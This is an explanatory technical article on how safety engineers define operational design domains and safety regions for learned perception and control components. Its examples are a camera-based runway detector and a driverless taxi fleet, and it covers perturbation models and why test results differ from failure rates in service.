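# Safe operating regions of learned components, and miles or flight hours as reliability evidence

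## What an operating envelope is and what has to be shown about it

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which people may use a machine. The best-known example is an aircraft's flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which that type may fly. The manufacturer has shown, by calculation and flight test, that the wings carry the load and the controls respond throughout the envelope. Flight outside it is usually dangerous.

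Engineers now use neural networks for part of the seeing and steering in aircraft and road vehicles. Such a network is a learned component, meaning that its developers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. Like the maker of a wing, they must show the public in which conditions the component works safely and where those conditions end, for example in haze or gusting wind. They must also show how rarely it fails in use. Both are harder to show for a network than for a wing, and people easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

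### Learned components that see and steer

A perception component turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a landing aid for small aircraft by the company Daedalean, whose only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and conventional software crops the image around it. A network then works out the runway's geometry from the crop, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway and how far it has strayed from the intended glide path. Pilots already get similar guidance from the instrument landing system, which uses one radio signal from the ground to mark the runway centreline and another to mark the descent angle (Military Aerospace, *How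 aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway*). The camera system needs no ground equipment, but it only advises the pilot and works only by day, in clear weather and on hard runways.

A camera-based runway detector of this kind is the first of two running examples. The technology is young. Airbus showed a version at the VivaTech fair in 2026, and Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas* (2026) describes it as still at the research stage.

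A control component chooses actions. In a car, it might take the estimated position in the lane, the speed and the bend ahead, and return a steering angle many times a second. Developers can train it to copy recorded drivers, or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network according to rewards for the results of its actions. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, reinforcement learning can produce very effective controllers for complicated machines, but these controllers can become unstable and cause crashes. An unstable steering controller might correct slightly too much, carrying the car past the middle of the lane, and then make a larger correction back, so that the car weaves. Aviation guidance has only recently begun to cover reinforcement learning, in the proposed Issue 03 of the concept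 paper, which EASA (2026) opened to comment until 12 August.

The second running example is a fleet of driverless taxis that carry passengers through a stated part of a city. Perception and control may both be learned, and there is no pilot to ignore a bad reading. The fleet also produces a kind of evidence that an experimental landing aid cannot, because its cars cover large distances in ordinary traffic every day.

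### Why a passed test shows less about a network than about a bolt

A bolt that holds a load of 10 kilonewtons will also hold any smaller load, because a smaller load puts less stress on the steel. One test therefore covers a whole range of loads.

Nothing comparable connects the inputs of a runway detector. EASA gives the input of the Daedalean network as colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 786,432 numbers, and if each number takes one of 256 levels, the count of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Nearly all of these images are static that no camera would record. Those that a camera on an aircraft's nose could record are still too many to test, and a network that handles two similar images correctly may fail on a third that lies between them. The National Academies make the general point that data specify what a learned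 component should do, and that because the data are always incomplete, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that inputs between the training examples will produce outputs between the corresponding answers.

EASA writes a version of that assumption as a formula, which it calls the stability of the model:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

If an input x and a slightly altered copy x′ differ by less than a small amount δ, the network's outputs f(x) and f(x′) must differ by less than a small amount ε. Trained networks often violate this condition, and attackers exploit this by searching for tiny changes to an input that produce large changes in the output.

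A network can also give correct answers for a bad reason. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Tests on more pictures from the same collection would have confirmed its accuracy without exposing this flaw. For this reason, developers of runway detectors keep whole airports out of training. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of about 110,000 synthetic approach images, uses roughly half of the airports for training and the other half for testing. This split removes one source of misleadingly high scores, but the assurance case still rests on a sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assurance of a neural network often consists in practice of evaluation on held-out data, because engineers cannot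 trace its behaviour back to written requirements as they do for ordinary software.

### From the flight envelope to the safety region

A learned component's operating conditions can be a small part of the aircraft's flight envelope. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) draws the envelope as a region on a chart of altitude against Mach number (airspeed as a fraction of the speed of sound). It then describes a hypothetical learned component that works only during take-off. The component's conditions fill a small area at the bottom of the chart, from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above.

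A formal list of this kind, with parameters and ranges, is called an operational design domain, or ODD. The term came from the car industry and can apply to a whole vehicle or to a single learned component, though EASA uses "operational domain" for the system and reserves "ODD" for the component. The National Academies give the example of an automated driving system for freeways, by day, in good weather. Bougacha and colleagues define the runway detector's ODD mostly by geometry. The aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the start of the landing surface, no more than 3 degrees to either side of the centreline, on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, in clear weather.

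An ODD describes intended operating conditions, but the take-off example shows that the network's limits and its actual use can both differ from them. The designers have too little data from airfields below sea level, so they restrict the network to altitudes of zero and above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so actual use extends to about Mach 0.5.

The safety region is the set of conditions in which tests or proofs have shown that the component meets its safety requirement. For example, the runway detector might have to find the runway in at least 999 of 1,000 pictures, and in light haze it might do so only up to 5,200 metres away. If the ODD extends to 6,000 metres, the safety region in that haze stops 800 metres short. The edge of the safety region, here 5,200 metres, is called the boundary. Beyond it, the component violates the requirement, or does so too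 often. Engineers choose the limits of the ODD, but they have to discover the boundary, which may move when a second condition changes.

The envelope's boundary also differs from the edge of the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes three sets of inputs: those the ODD allows, those that resemble the training data, and those on which the model is acceptably accurate. A model can work well on some inputs unlike its training data and fail on others that closely resemble it.

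### Noise, disturbance and the closed loop

Noise and disturbance both push a component towards its boundary. Noise is error or degradation in the component's input, as when low sun washes out the runway markings in the camera image. Disturbance is an outside influence on the vehicle's motion, such as a gust that pushes the aircraft off the centreline. Rain causes both for a taxi, because it blurs the camera image and makes the road slippery.

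The distinction matters most in a closed loop, a test or analysis in which the component's outputs move the vehicle and so change its next inputs. Scoring the detector on stored pictures is not a closed-loop test, because a wrong answer on one picture doesn't affect the next. If the same detector is connected to an autopilot, a small error to the right steers the aircraft to the left, the following pictures show the runway from a more unusual angle, and the error may grow. The Daedalean project used conventional filtering of the position estimates to stop the chance of error from building up over successive frames. EASA notes that the reports on the system discuss a link to an autopilot, but that the flight tests did not include one.

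### Counting failures

Exposure is the total miles driven or hours flown over which failures are counted. Twenty aircraft that each fly 500 hours give 10,000 flight hours of exposure. The operational profile is the share of that exposure in each condition. A taxi fleet might drive 68 of every 100 miles in dry daylight, 25 in dry darkness, 6 in rain and 1 in fog.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per mile or per flight hour. If the twenty crews lose runway guidance twice in their 10,000 hours, the estimated rate is about 2 per 10,000 hours, though two events are too few for a precise estimate. The kind of failure has to be stated because a single rate would hide differences in danger. EASA counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures, but a detector that reports no runway is less dangerous than one that marks a taxiway as the runway.

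EASA also defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its function "under specified conditions, without failure, for a specified period of time". With a constant failure rate λ, that probability over t hours is e^(−λt), so a rate of 2 failures per 10,000 hours gives a 99.8% chance of ten hours without failure. The definition combines two claims that need separate evidence.

### Safe under these conditions, or rare in use

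One claim is that the component is safe under stated conditions. The other is that it fails less often than a stated rate in use. The operational profile links them:

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₙλₙ

Each p is the share of exposure in one condition, and each λ on the right is the failure rate in that condition.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer extends the runway detector's ODD to light fog and tests it on 500 foggy approaches across several fog densities. It finds the runway every time. Its true chance of a miss in fog could still be 1 in 2,000, because a detector with that miss rate would pass all 500 trials about 78% of the time. Suppose it is 1 in 2,000, that the chance of a miss in clear air is 1 in a million, and that each flight hour contains one approach. If fog covers 1% of approaches, as the developer assumed, the detector would miss the runway about 6 times per million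 flight hours. The same detector at a foggy coastal airport, with fog on 20% of approaches, would miss it about 101 times per million.

Training tends to make this worse. The National Academies explain that statistical learning achieves a low average error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so error rates rise when rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with a different mix of patients.

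The inference also fails in the other direction, because a good record in some conditions doesn't show that a system is safe in others. If a taxi fleet drives a million miles in a dry, sunny city without a crash, that record is evidence about the crash rate for those miles, and we can calculate how low a rate it supports. It provides no evidence about fog, since the fleet drove in none. If the cars would crash once in every 1,000 foggy miles, moving them to a city where 2% of miles are foggy would lead to about 20 crashes in fog per million miles.

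A mathematical proof that the component meets its requirement everywhere in a region comes closer to settling both claims than any set of tests. The failure rate in use would still depend on how often the vehicle leaves the region and whether anything detects this. As the National Academies point out, the check on the ODD may itself rely on a learned component, and then it makes errors too.

### The order of the work

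A safety assessment first decides which failures matter and how much. EASA judges that the advisory landing system could contribute to failures up to the "hazardous" class, the second most serious in aviation, and that linking it to an autopilot would raise the possibility of more severe ones. The severity determines how low the failure rate must be. A developer then works through the following steps, and a reviewer checks them in the same order.

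1. State the envelope, as an ODD for the vehicle and for each learned component in it.
2. Choose the noise and the disturbances to test against, with a reason for each kind and for how strong it should be.
3. Find the boundary by testing, or prove by calculation that the component is safe throughout a region.
4. Fit a runtime monitor, a separate check that detects in service when the component is leaving its ODD or safety region, and decide what the vehicle does when the monitor trips.
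5. Count exposure and failures in use, and turn the count into an upper confidence bound, a failure rate that the true one lies below with a stated level of confidence.
6. After a change to the network, the vehicle or the area of use, decide how much of the earlier exposure still counts.

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask an applicant where the intended domain ends, what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones, and how the operator will notice declining performance or data drift after deployment.

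## Writing down the operating envelope

To define an operating envelope, engineers first describe in plain terms what the system is for, which in aviation is called a concept of operations. For the runway detector, this might be one sentence, such as "A camera helps the pilot of a civil aircraft judge position during the final approach." From this description, engineers derive the operational domain of the whole system, then decide how much of it each part must cover. The learned component's share is its operational design domain (ODD). Finally, they turn the ODD into requirements on the data for training and testing the network.

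Kaakai and colleagues treat the middle step as allocation, the way aircraft engineers pass requirements down from the aircraft to its parts. Each parameter gets a range and, where it matters, a distribution. The parameters cover the surroundings, such as wind or image brightness; the aircraft's state, such as altitude or pitch; and the system's health, such as whether it must still work with a failed sensor. The component's ODD may be wider than the operational domain, which gives the network a margin, or narrower where data are scarce.

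Later design steps can also force changes to the ODD. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, began with a runway detector that had to work anywhere on a normal approach. An object detector alone cannot tell which of two parallel runways the crew means to use, so they limited the ODD to scenes in which the aircraft is on approach to only one. They then limited it to clear daylight because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not render bad weather or a realistic night. The system's designers have to accept each such change, because it also narrows what the aircraft may do. The daylight limit came from the image software and not from any known weakness of the detector, but the two kinds of limit look the same in a finished ODD.

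### Data inside and outside the ODD

Kaakai and colleagues classify the inputs a component could receive by where they fall relative to these ranges, and they show each category on their take-off chart. They distinguish the network from the learned component that contains it, which also includes the conventional software that prepares the network's inputs. The component's ODD is the take-off region already described, up to Mach 0.4 and 15,000 feet, and the network's ODD is the part of that region at or above sea level. The table gives the categories for the network.

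| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that occurs | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
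| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same point, wrongly scaled to 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the listed ranges, but outside the ODD if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in air warmer than the training data |

A point's category depends on whether it is judged against the network's ODD or the component's. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the network but a feasible corner case for the component, so the surrounding software has to intercept it and pass the task to another function.

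The category also determines the remedy. Software can catch an outlier by comparing the input with the ranges. An inlier passes that check, so catching it takes an independent measurement, such as a second altimeter that still reads 20,000 feet. Novelty is the hardest to deal with. In the example, the network gives Mach 0.3 the response that would be correct for Mach 0.225, because the ODD lists only altitude and speed, not air temperature. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a check in service may never detect such a case, since designers who knew which measurement would reveal it would have put that measurement in the ODD. The remaining defences are to search thoroughly for missing parameters before service and to analyse flight data afterwards.

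### A worked example from collision avoidance

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines the operating envelope of PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. PYCASX imitates ACAS X, which looks up its advice in tables too large for much certified avionics hardware, and uses neural networks to compress those tables. The team, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), writes a concept of operations, defines the operational domain, breaks the system into functions, and derives an operational design domain (ODD) for each learned component. Only then does it choose the network's inputs.

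Their operational domain is a table in which each row includes or excludes a condition. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical speeds up to 5,000 feet per minute, and excludes adverse weather. They then check whether each row matters to the network that advises pilots to climb or descend. They replace absolute altitude with relative altitude, because only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft matters. The network looks up to 60 seconds ahead, and each aircraft can climb or descend 5,000 feet in that time, so relative altitude ranges from −10,000 to +10,000 feet. Two more columns record each parameter's distribution and the sensor that supplies it.

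The DLR table for the horizontal network has 16 attributes, while an earlier ODD for a similar system, from EASA's MLEAP research project, lists six ranges. One of the DLR attributes limits the traffic to aeroplanes. Under the MLEAP ODD, a developer could include helicopters in the training data without breaking any stated condition.

The DLR table also has weaknesses. It sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, in line with earlier research, although no pilot can react that fast. Read literally, the table would place every encounter with a human crew outside the ODD. The distribution column is blank except for constants, because the other entries depend on data not yet collected. The method also assumes that any attribute missing from the table has no effect, and novelty data violate that assumption.

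### The approach cone of the runway detector

The limits that Bougacha and colleagues set on distance and path angle for the runway detector form a cone that narrows towards the runway. They measure the sideways angle from the runway threshold, where the landing surface starts, and the descent angle from a point on the centreline 305 metres beyond it. At 6,000 metres out, the aircraft may be up to 314 metres to either side of the centreline and between 198 and 574 metres high. At 280 metres, it may be up to about 15 metres to either side and between 18 and 53 metres high. The ODD ends there, so it excludes touchdown.

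The camera is fixed to the aircraft, so the ODD must also limit the aircraft's orientation. Pitch, the nose-up or nose-down angle, may range from −15 to +5 degrees throughout the approach. Yaw, here the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's, and roll, the bank of the wings, have tighter limits closer to the runway.

| Distance to threshold | Yaw | Roll | Room either side of centreline at start of segment | Height at start of segment |
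|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 4,500 m | ±24° | ±30° | 314 m | 198 to 574 m |
| 4,500 to 2,500 m | ±24° | ±15° | 236 m | 151 to 437 m |
| 2,500 to 280 m | ±18.5° | ±10° | 131 m | 88 to 255 m |

The last two columns follow from the path angles by trigonometry. The yaw limits keep the threshold within the camera's 60-degree field of view. If the aircraft is 3 degrees to one side of the centreline and points a further 24 degrees away, the threshold appears 27 degrees from the middle of an image that extends 30 degrees each way.

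The remaining conditions are less exact. The runway must have the painted threshold stripes that pilots call the piano. The airports come from the 300 busiest in the world, cut to 260 by removing those with poor satellite images. The ODD gives no ranges for time of day or weather. It allows only daylight and optimal weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot show anything else. A commercial product would need numbers, such as a minimum visibility. Cappi and colleagues add that each weather condition must also be expressed as something measurable in the image, such as a range of contrast or brightness, and that the condition's distribution can differ between airports, as it does between Toulouse and Montreal.

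### From ranges to a dataset

Bougacha and colleagues use a scenario file to turn the ranges into images. The file sets the image size and field of view and lists poses, each with a position, three rotation angles, a target runway, a date and a time. A program draws ten random poses for each of the three segments at each of about 980 runways, roughly 29,400 in all. Three satellite-image services and two flight simulators then render the same poses. That could have given nearly 150,000 images, but the team discarded many, including some where the camera was inside a hillside.

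Cappi and colleagues group the requirements for such a dataset into four kinds. The source must suit the purpose, the labels must be accurate, the data must cover the ODD (completeness), and each parameter must follow its specified distribution (representativeness). For their earlier dataset, they checked completeness by plotting aircraft positions in the cone, and representativeness by comparing image properties, such as the size and shape of the box around the runway, between training and test images. They left open whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough.

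A dataset that looks complete can still have few examples at the corners. If the program draws each of the six position and rotation values evenly and independently, about 74% of poses have at least one value in the top or bottom tenth of its range. On average, only one pose in 15,625 has all six values there, so the 29,400 poses would contain about two. Developers who want evidence about the corners have to place poses there deliberately.

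Uniform sampling also differs from real flying. A third of the samples put the aircraft more than 2 degrees off the centreline, which is 210 metres at the far end of the cone, and few airline approaches probably stray that far. The dataset helps find where the detector fails, but its average score does not estimate the failure rate in service, because conditions do not appear in it as often as they do in the operational profile. The generator also accepts bell-shaped distributions and recorded flight paths, so a developer could build a second test set that matches actual use.

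### Parameters that depend on one another

A plain list of ranges allows every combination of values within them. The approach cone partly avoids this problem because its yaw and roll limits change with distance. Suppose a developer replaced its three segments with one row per parameter, allowing ±24 degrees of yaw and ±30 degrees of roll at every distance. About 46% of the combinations of distance, yaw and roll in that list would lie outside the actual ODD, including a 30-degree bank 300 metres from the runway. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their table. If the permitted speed depends on the flight rules in force, the table can show only the union of the speed ranges.

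Rotations affect each other in a less obvious way. If an aircraft banks 30 degrees and then lowers its nose by 15 degrees relative to its own tilted frame, its heading also changes by about 7.6 degrees. A pose with an initial yaw of 20 degrees can therefore end up beyond the limit of 24, even though the program drew each number within its range. The image sources also disagree by a few metres about where runways lie, so a pose near the edge of the cone can end up outside it.

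Bougacha and colleagues use tolerance margins and a band they call the Extended ODD, which covers cases where a parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. They apply the test to each runway in view, not to the whole image. For example, an aircraft may be lined up with one of two parallel runways 300 metres apart. Between 6,000 and about 5,720 metres out, it is also within 3 degrees of the other runway's centreline, so both runways are in the ODD on that measure. The other runway is then in the extended band until the aircraft is about 2,850 metres out. After that, it is outside the extended band too.

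One detector was trained only on runways inside the ODD, and another was also trained on runways in the extended band. The first still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in the band, and the second found 7,808. On runways strictly inside the ODD, the second detector scored lower (0.63 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect), largely because the scoring counted each runway it found in the band as a false alarm. Neither result is surprising, since a runway looks nearly the same from 2.9 degrees off the centreline as from 3.1. Nothing in the image shows a detector where the written limit is, so something else in the aircraft has to enforce it.

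### How road vehicles use the same idea

Carmakers usually write the ODD for the whole vehicle and then test it against scenarios. The standard ISO 34503, which Cappi et al. and Werner et al. both draw on, sorts conditions into scenery (such as road type), environment (such as rain) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). It also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is everything the vehicle may meet. No one can specify the target domain completely. Designers try to bring the ODD close to it and must ensure that the system is switched off outside the ODD.

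For the driverless taxi fleet, one row might include rain up to a stated intensity and another might exclude unpaved roads. A scenario would combine conditions from several rows with a sequence of events, such as a cyclist swinging out around a parked van as the taxi approaches on a wet street at dusk. It tests the whole vehicle's behaviour over several seconds. The aviation categories instead apply to single data points for one component, and they determine which data may train it, which must test it, and which the surrounding system must intercept.

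Kaakai and colleagues give several reasons for not adopting the automotive approach directly, including stricter assurance requirements and the need to fit existing aviation standards. In practice the two approaches complement each other, because a scenario does not specify how often rain should appear in the training images, and a list of data ranges cannot represent a sequence of events. Werner and colleagues acknowledge the second gap in their own table. Cappi and colleagues therefore propose adding scenarios to the approach cone, such as a crosswind landing in which the pilot points the nose into the wind and straightens the aircraft just before touchdown.

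### The dispute over human-readable conditions

ED-324/ARP6983, the draft industry standard that the aviation work follows, calls for a list of parameters that people can read. Cappi and colleagues write that each parameter must have a recognised name, a defined type and a meaning people can understand. The list has to be readable because a pilot must know whether the current approach is within the limits, and an inspector must trace each limit to a test.

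One objection to written conditions is that a network receives only pixels, and images that meet the same conditions can still differ in ways that greatly affect its performance. The runway dataset provides good evidence of this. All five image sources rendered the same poses in clear daylight, so the written operational design domain was the same for each. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on images from the simulator X-Plane, and it did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from every other source. The written conditions did not include whatever caused the difference, which may have been something like the texture of the runway surface.

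The opposite mismatch occurs when the list contains a condition that the network cannot observe. The ODD requires threshold stripes, but in these images a runway 45 metres wide covers about 7 pixels at 6,000 metres, and a single stripe, about 1.8 metres wide, covers roughly a quarter of a pixel. The condition may still help a person choose airports, but at that distance it does not describe anything in the detector's input.

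One proposed remedy is to translate the list into terms closer to the input. Cappi and colleagues project the approach cone through the camera's geometry to find where the runway can appear in the image and at what size. Werner and colleagues add sensor properties such as resolution and noise.

Cappi and colleagues also ask experts to sort visible features by how much a runway detector should rely on them. The runway's four-sided outline and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may support a detection, but the detector must work without them. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference, and cars or a central divider indicate a motorway rather than a runway. Engineers then check whether the detector relies on the right features by using explanation methods, which estimate the parts of an image that influenced an output. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge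 that the sorting changes with distance, because a motorway and a runway can show the same outline and no legible markings from far away. Werner and colleagues raise the more basic problem that developers do not know which patterns in the data, known or unknown, matter most to what the network learns.

A more radical option is to drop the list and define the domain by similarity to the training data. This definition is closer to what the network learned from, but a pilot cannot read it, and Dario and colleagues have shown why similarity does not guarantee accuracy. It is better to keep the written list for deciding when people may use the system, but not to treat coverage of its ranges as proof that the tests covered everything the network can distinguish.

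### Where the rules stand

No aviation rule yet requires an ODD in the form described here. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb reported on 10 September that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to them, so EASA had not adopted it. A planned second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

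The concept paper is also unfinished. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. It extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA still called it a proposed issue in its September conference paper, so Issue 02, from March 2024, is the latest completed version.

Publication of ED-324/ARP6983, the joint standard from the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International, has been delayed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on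 31 December 2026, with companion papers on use cases and reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

Until these texts are final, developers must settle some basic questions themselves. Werner and colleagues could not tell from EASA's guidance whether a developer may derive the component's ODD from the data collected or must derive it only from the system's requirements, and they chose the second reading. The answer matters for the runway detector, whose daylight limit came from the images its developers could obtain.

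## Choosing the noise and disturbance to test against

An ODD may allow light rain, but a tester still has to decide how light rain changes a camera image and a tyre's grip. Each decision produces a perturbation, a change of defined strength that the tester applies to the component's input or to the vehicle's motion. The boundary the tests find holds only for the perturbations tested. A runway detector may tolerate every level of blur and still fail in glare from a low sun, which the tests will miss if they don't include glare.

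EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024) sorts changes to images into pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario levels. For the driverless taxi, examples might be, in that order, sensor grain, fog, a pedestrian behind an umbrella, a crowd on the road, and a cyclist who swings out around a van. Most robustness tests cover only the first two levels, and the models below mainly describe those.

### Small changes to any pixel

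The simplest model allows every change to an image that alters no pixel value by more than a set amount ε:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and the left-hand side is the largest change in any single value. The images that satisfy the condition form a norm ball of radius ε around x. If ε is 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, people cannot see the difference. The ball is popular because it suits mathematical proof and contains the tiny changes attackers look for.

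The ball is a poor model of physical noise. Suppose the camera's grain has a standard deviation of 2 levels. The largest error among the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 colour image will typically be about 10 levels, so the ball needs a radius of about 10 to contain ordinary grain. A ball that large also contains patterns tailored to deceive the network, which no sensor would produce by chance. Yet it excludes ordinary changes in the image. If the aircraft banks by 2 degrees, points near the edge of the image move by about 9 pixels, and values change by far more than 10 levels wherever white paint replaces dark tarmac.

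Engineers can measure grain by photographing an evenly lit surface many times. That measurement supports a random model, in which each pixel's error has a known spread, better than it supports any particular ε.

### Weather, blur and sensor grain

Natural corruptions take the form x′ = T(x; s), where T is a fixed kind of change, such as blur, and s is its severity. For example, s sets the width of the smear for blur and the standard deviation of the noise for grain. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made this format standard in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 corruptions at five severities each.

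Fog has a physical formula:

I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

J is an object's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance in metres, and β is the rate at which contrast fades with distance. Meteorological visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains, is roughly 3/β. With a visibility of 10 kilometres, a runway 6,000 metres away keeps about 17% of its contrast, and one 280 metres away keeps 92%. Airports record visibility, so a developer can take the range and distribution of β from their records.

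Rain and glare are harder to reproduce. The date, time and runway heading give the sun's position, but not its reflections from wet tarmac. According to *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a dataset of drone images, formulas cannot reproduce rain and night scenes because these depend on the light sources, reflections and materials in each image.

Dario and colleagues measured how a runway detector's performance gets worse as image corruption becomes more severe. They trained a small network on synthetic images from the first version of the LARD collection, then applied five corruptions at three severities to 2,212 test images of other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. The error rate on the unaltered images was 20.2%.

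| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Excess brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Random grain | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

These results don't show that fog is the least dangerous condition. The severities have no common unit, so "large" fog and "large" grain are not equally likely or equally extreme. The fog in this set is also a texture laid over the whole picture, and it does not vary with distance as the formula does. *AegisBench* (2026), a robustness test for search-and-rescue drones, cites earlier work in which corruptions that followed the scene's geometry exposed failures that flat image filters missed.

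Other detectors do much worse in fog. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) added synthetic fog at ten severities to video of drones filmed from the ground. The detector's score fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog. Most of the fall came in fog they call light to moderate, with β between about 0.05 and 0.10. If those values are per metre, they correspond to visibilities of about 60 and 30 metres, which a meteorologist would call dense fog. A severity scale therefore has to be tied to measured visibility before anyone can use it to set an ODD limit.

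Training on foggy images raised the score at every fog level but lowered accuracy in clear air by 9.1%. A taxi fleet that drives 1 mile in 100 in fog would have that lower accuracy on most of the other 99.

The ranking of conditions also varies between tasks. The three person detectors in *AegisBench* lost at most 11% of their recall (the share of people found) in rain, but all of it in low light. *FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated camera and lidar data at three calibrated fog densities, which would allow the same kind of severity curve for road vehicles.

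### Changes of viewpoint

Turbulence tilts the image from a landing camera. The perturbation is again x′ = T(x; θ), but θ is now a physical quantity, such as the roll angle, with a permitted range. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis rotates the image about its centre, so this perturbation is almost exact, except that the corners must be filled with invented content.

In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) rotated 100 images from LARD 2.0 and adjusted their contrast. A network located the four corners of the runway, and a geometric solver calculated the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe tested roll ranges from ±2 to ±30 degrees. They associate up to 5 degrees with crosswinds and light turbulence, 10 to 15 with heavy turbulence, and 20 to 30 with severe wind shear or evasive manoeuvres. These figures are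 plausible, but they cite no recorded flights to support them. Airliners' flight recorders store roll angle, so a developer with access to that data could replace the estimates with a distribution of recorded angles for each part of the approach.

The system was most fragile close to the runway. Within about 2,600 metres, a roll of around 15 degrees left fewer than 10% of images within the permitted position error, whereas farther out it took about 30 degrees. Close to the runway, a requirement of 999 successes in 1,000 would fail at an angle smaller than 15 degrees, which could be within the 10 degrees of roll that the ODD for LARD 2.0 allows in the last 2,500 metres. The test also added its rotation to any bank already in the original picture, so the total bank could exceed the stated figure.

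### Gusts and slippery roads

A disturbance acts on the vehicle's motion, so its model needs a sequence over time:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), w(t))

The next state s, such as position and speed, depends on the current state, the control action u and the disturbance w. A bounded model assumes only that w stays within a limit at every step, and is used to check whether any permitted sequence of disturbances leads to a failure. A random model draws w from a probability distribution and is used to estimate how often failures occur.

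Engineers often model a single gust as a smooth bump in wind speed, w(x) = (U/2)(1 − cos(πx/H)), which rises to a peak U over a distance H and falls again over the same distance. Airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes use this shape to check structural strength. For a landing controller, engineers would justify the range of U and H using wind records from the intended airports. On roads, the usual parameter is the friction coefficient μ, the share of the vehicle's weight that the tyres can turn into braking force. Textbook values are about 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.4 on a poor wet surface and 0.1 on ice. Road authorities measure friction with instrumented vehicles.

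How long a disturbance keeps the same direction can matter as much as its size. A sideways gust of 5 metres per second that lasts 3 seconds can move an uncorrected aircraft by up to 15 metres, which is the distance from the centreline to the edge of the approach cone at 280 metres out. If a simulation uses the same wind speed but picks the gust's direction at random every tenth of a second, the aircraft typically moves less than 3 metres and almost never comes close to 15.

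### What counts as a failure

Most detection tests score one image at a time by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together. A detection counts if the overlap exceeds a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the score considerably. One detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained scored 0.97 on runways inside the ODD with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.81 with a threshold of 0.75.

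Overlap is also only weakly related to danger. In LARD 2.0's images, which are 1,024 pixels wide, a 45-metre runway is about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres. If the box is wrong only sideways, an error of 2 pixels gives an overlap of 0.54, which fails the threshold of 0.7 that Dario and colleagues used. That error is 13.5 metres, in a cone that extends 314 metres to each side. At 280 metres, a sideways error of 20 pixels gives an overlap of 0.75 and passes, although it is 6.3 metres, more than two-fifths of the distance from the centre of the cone to its edge.

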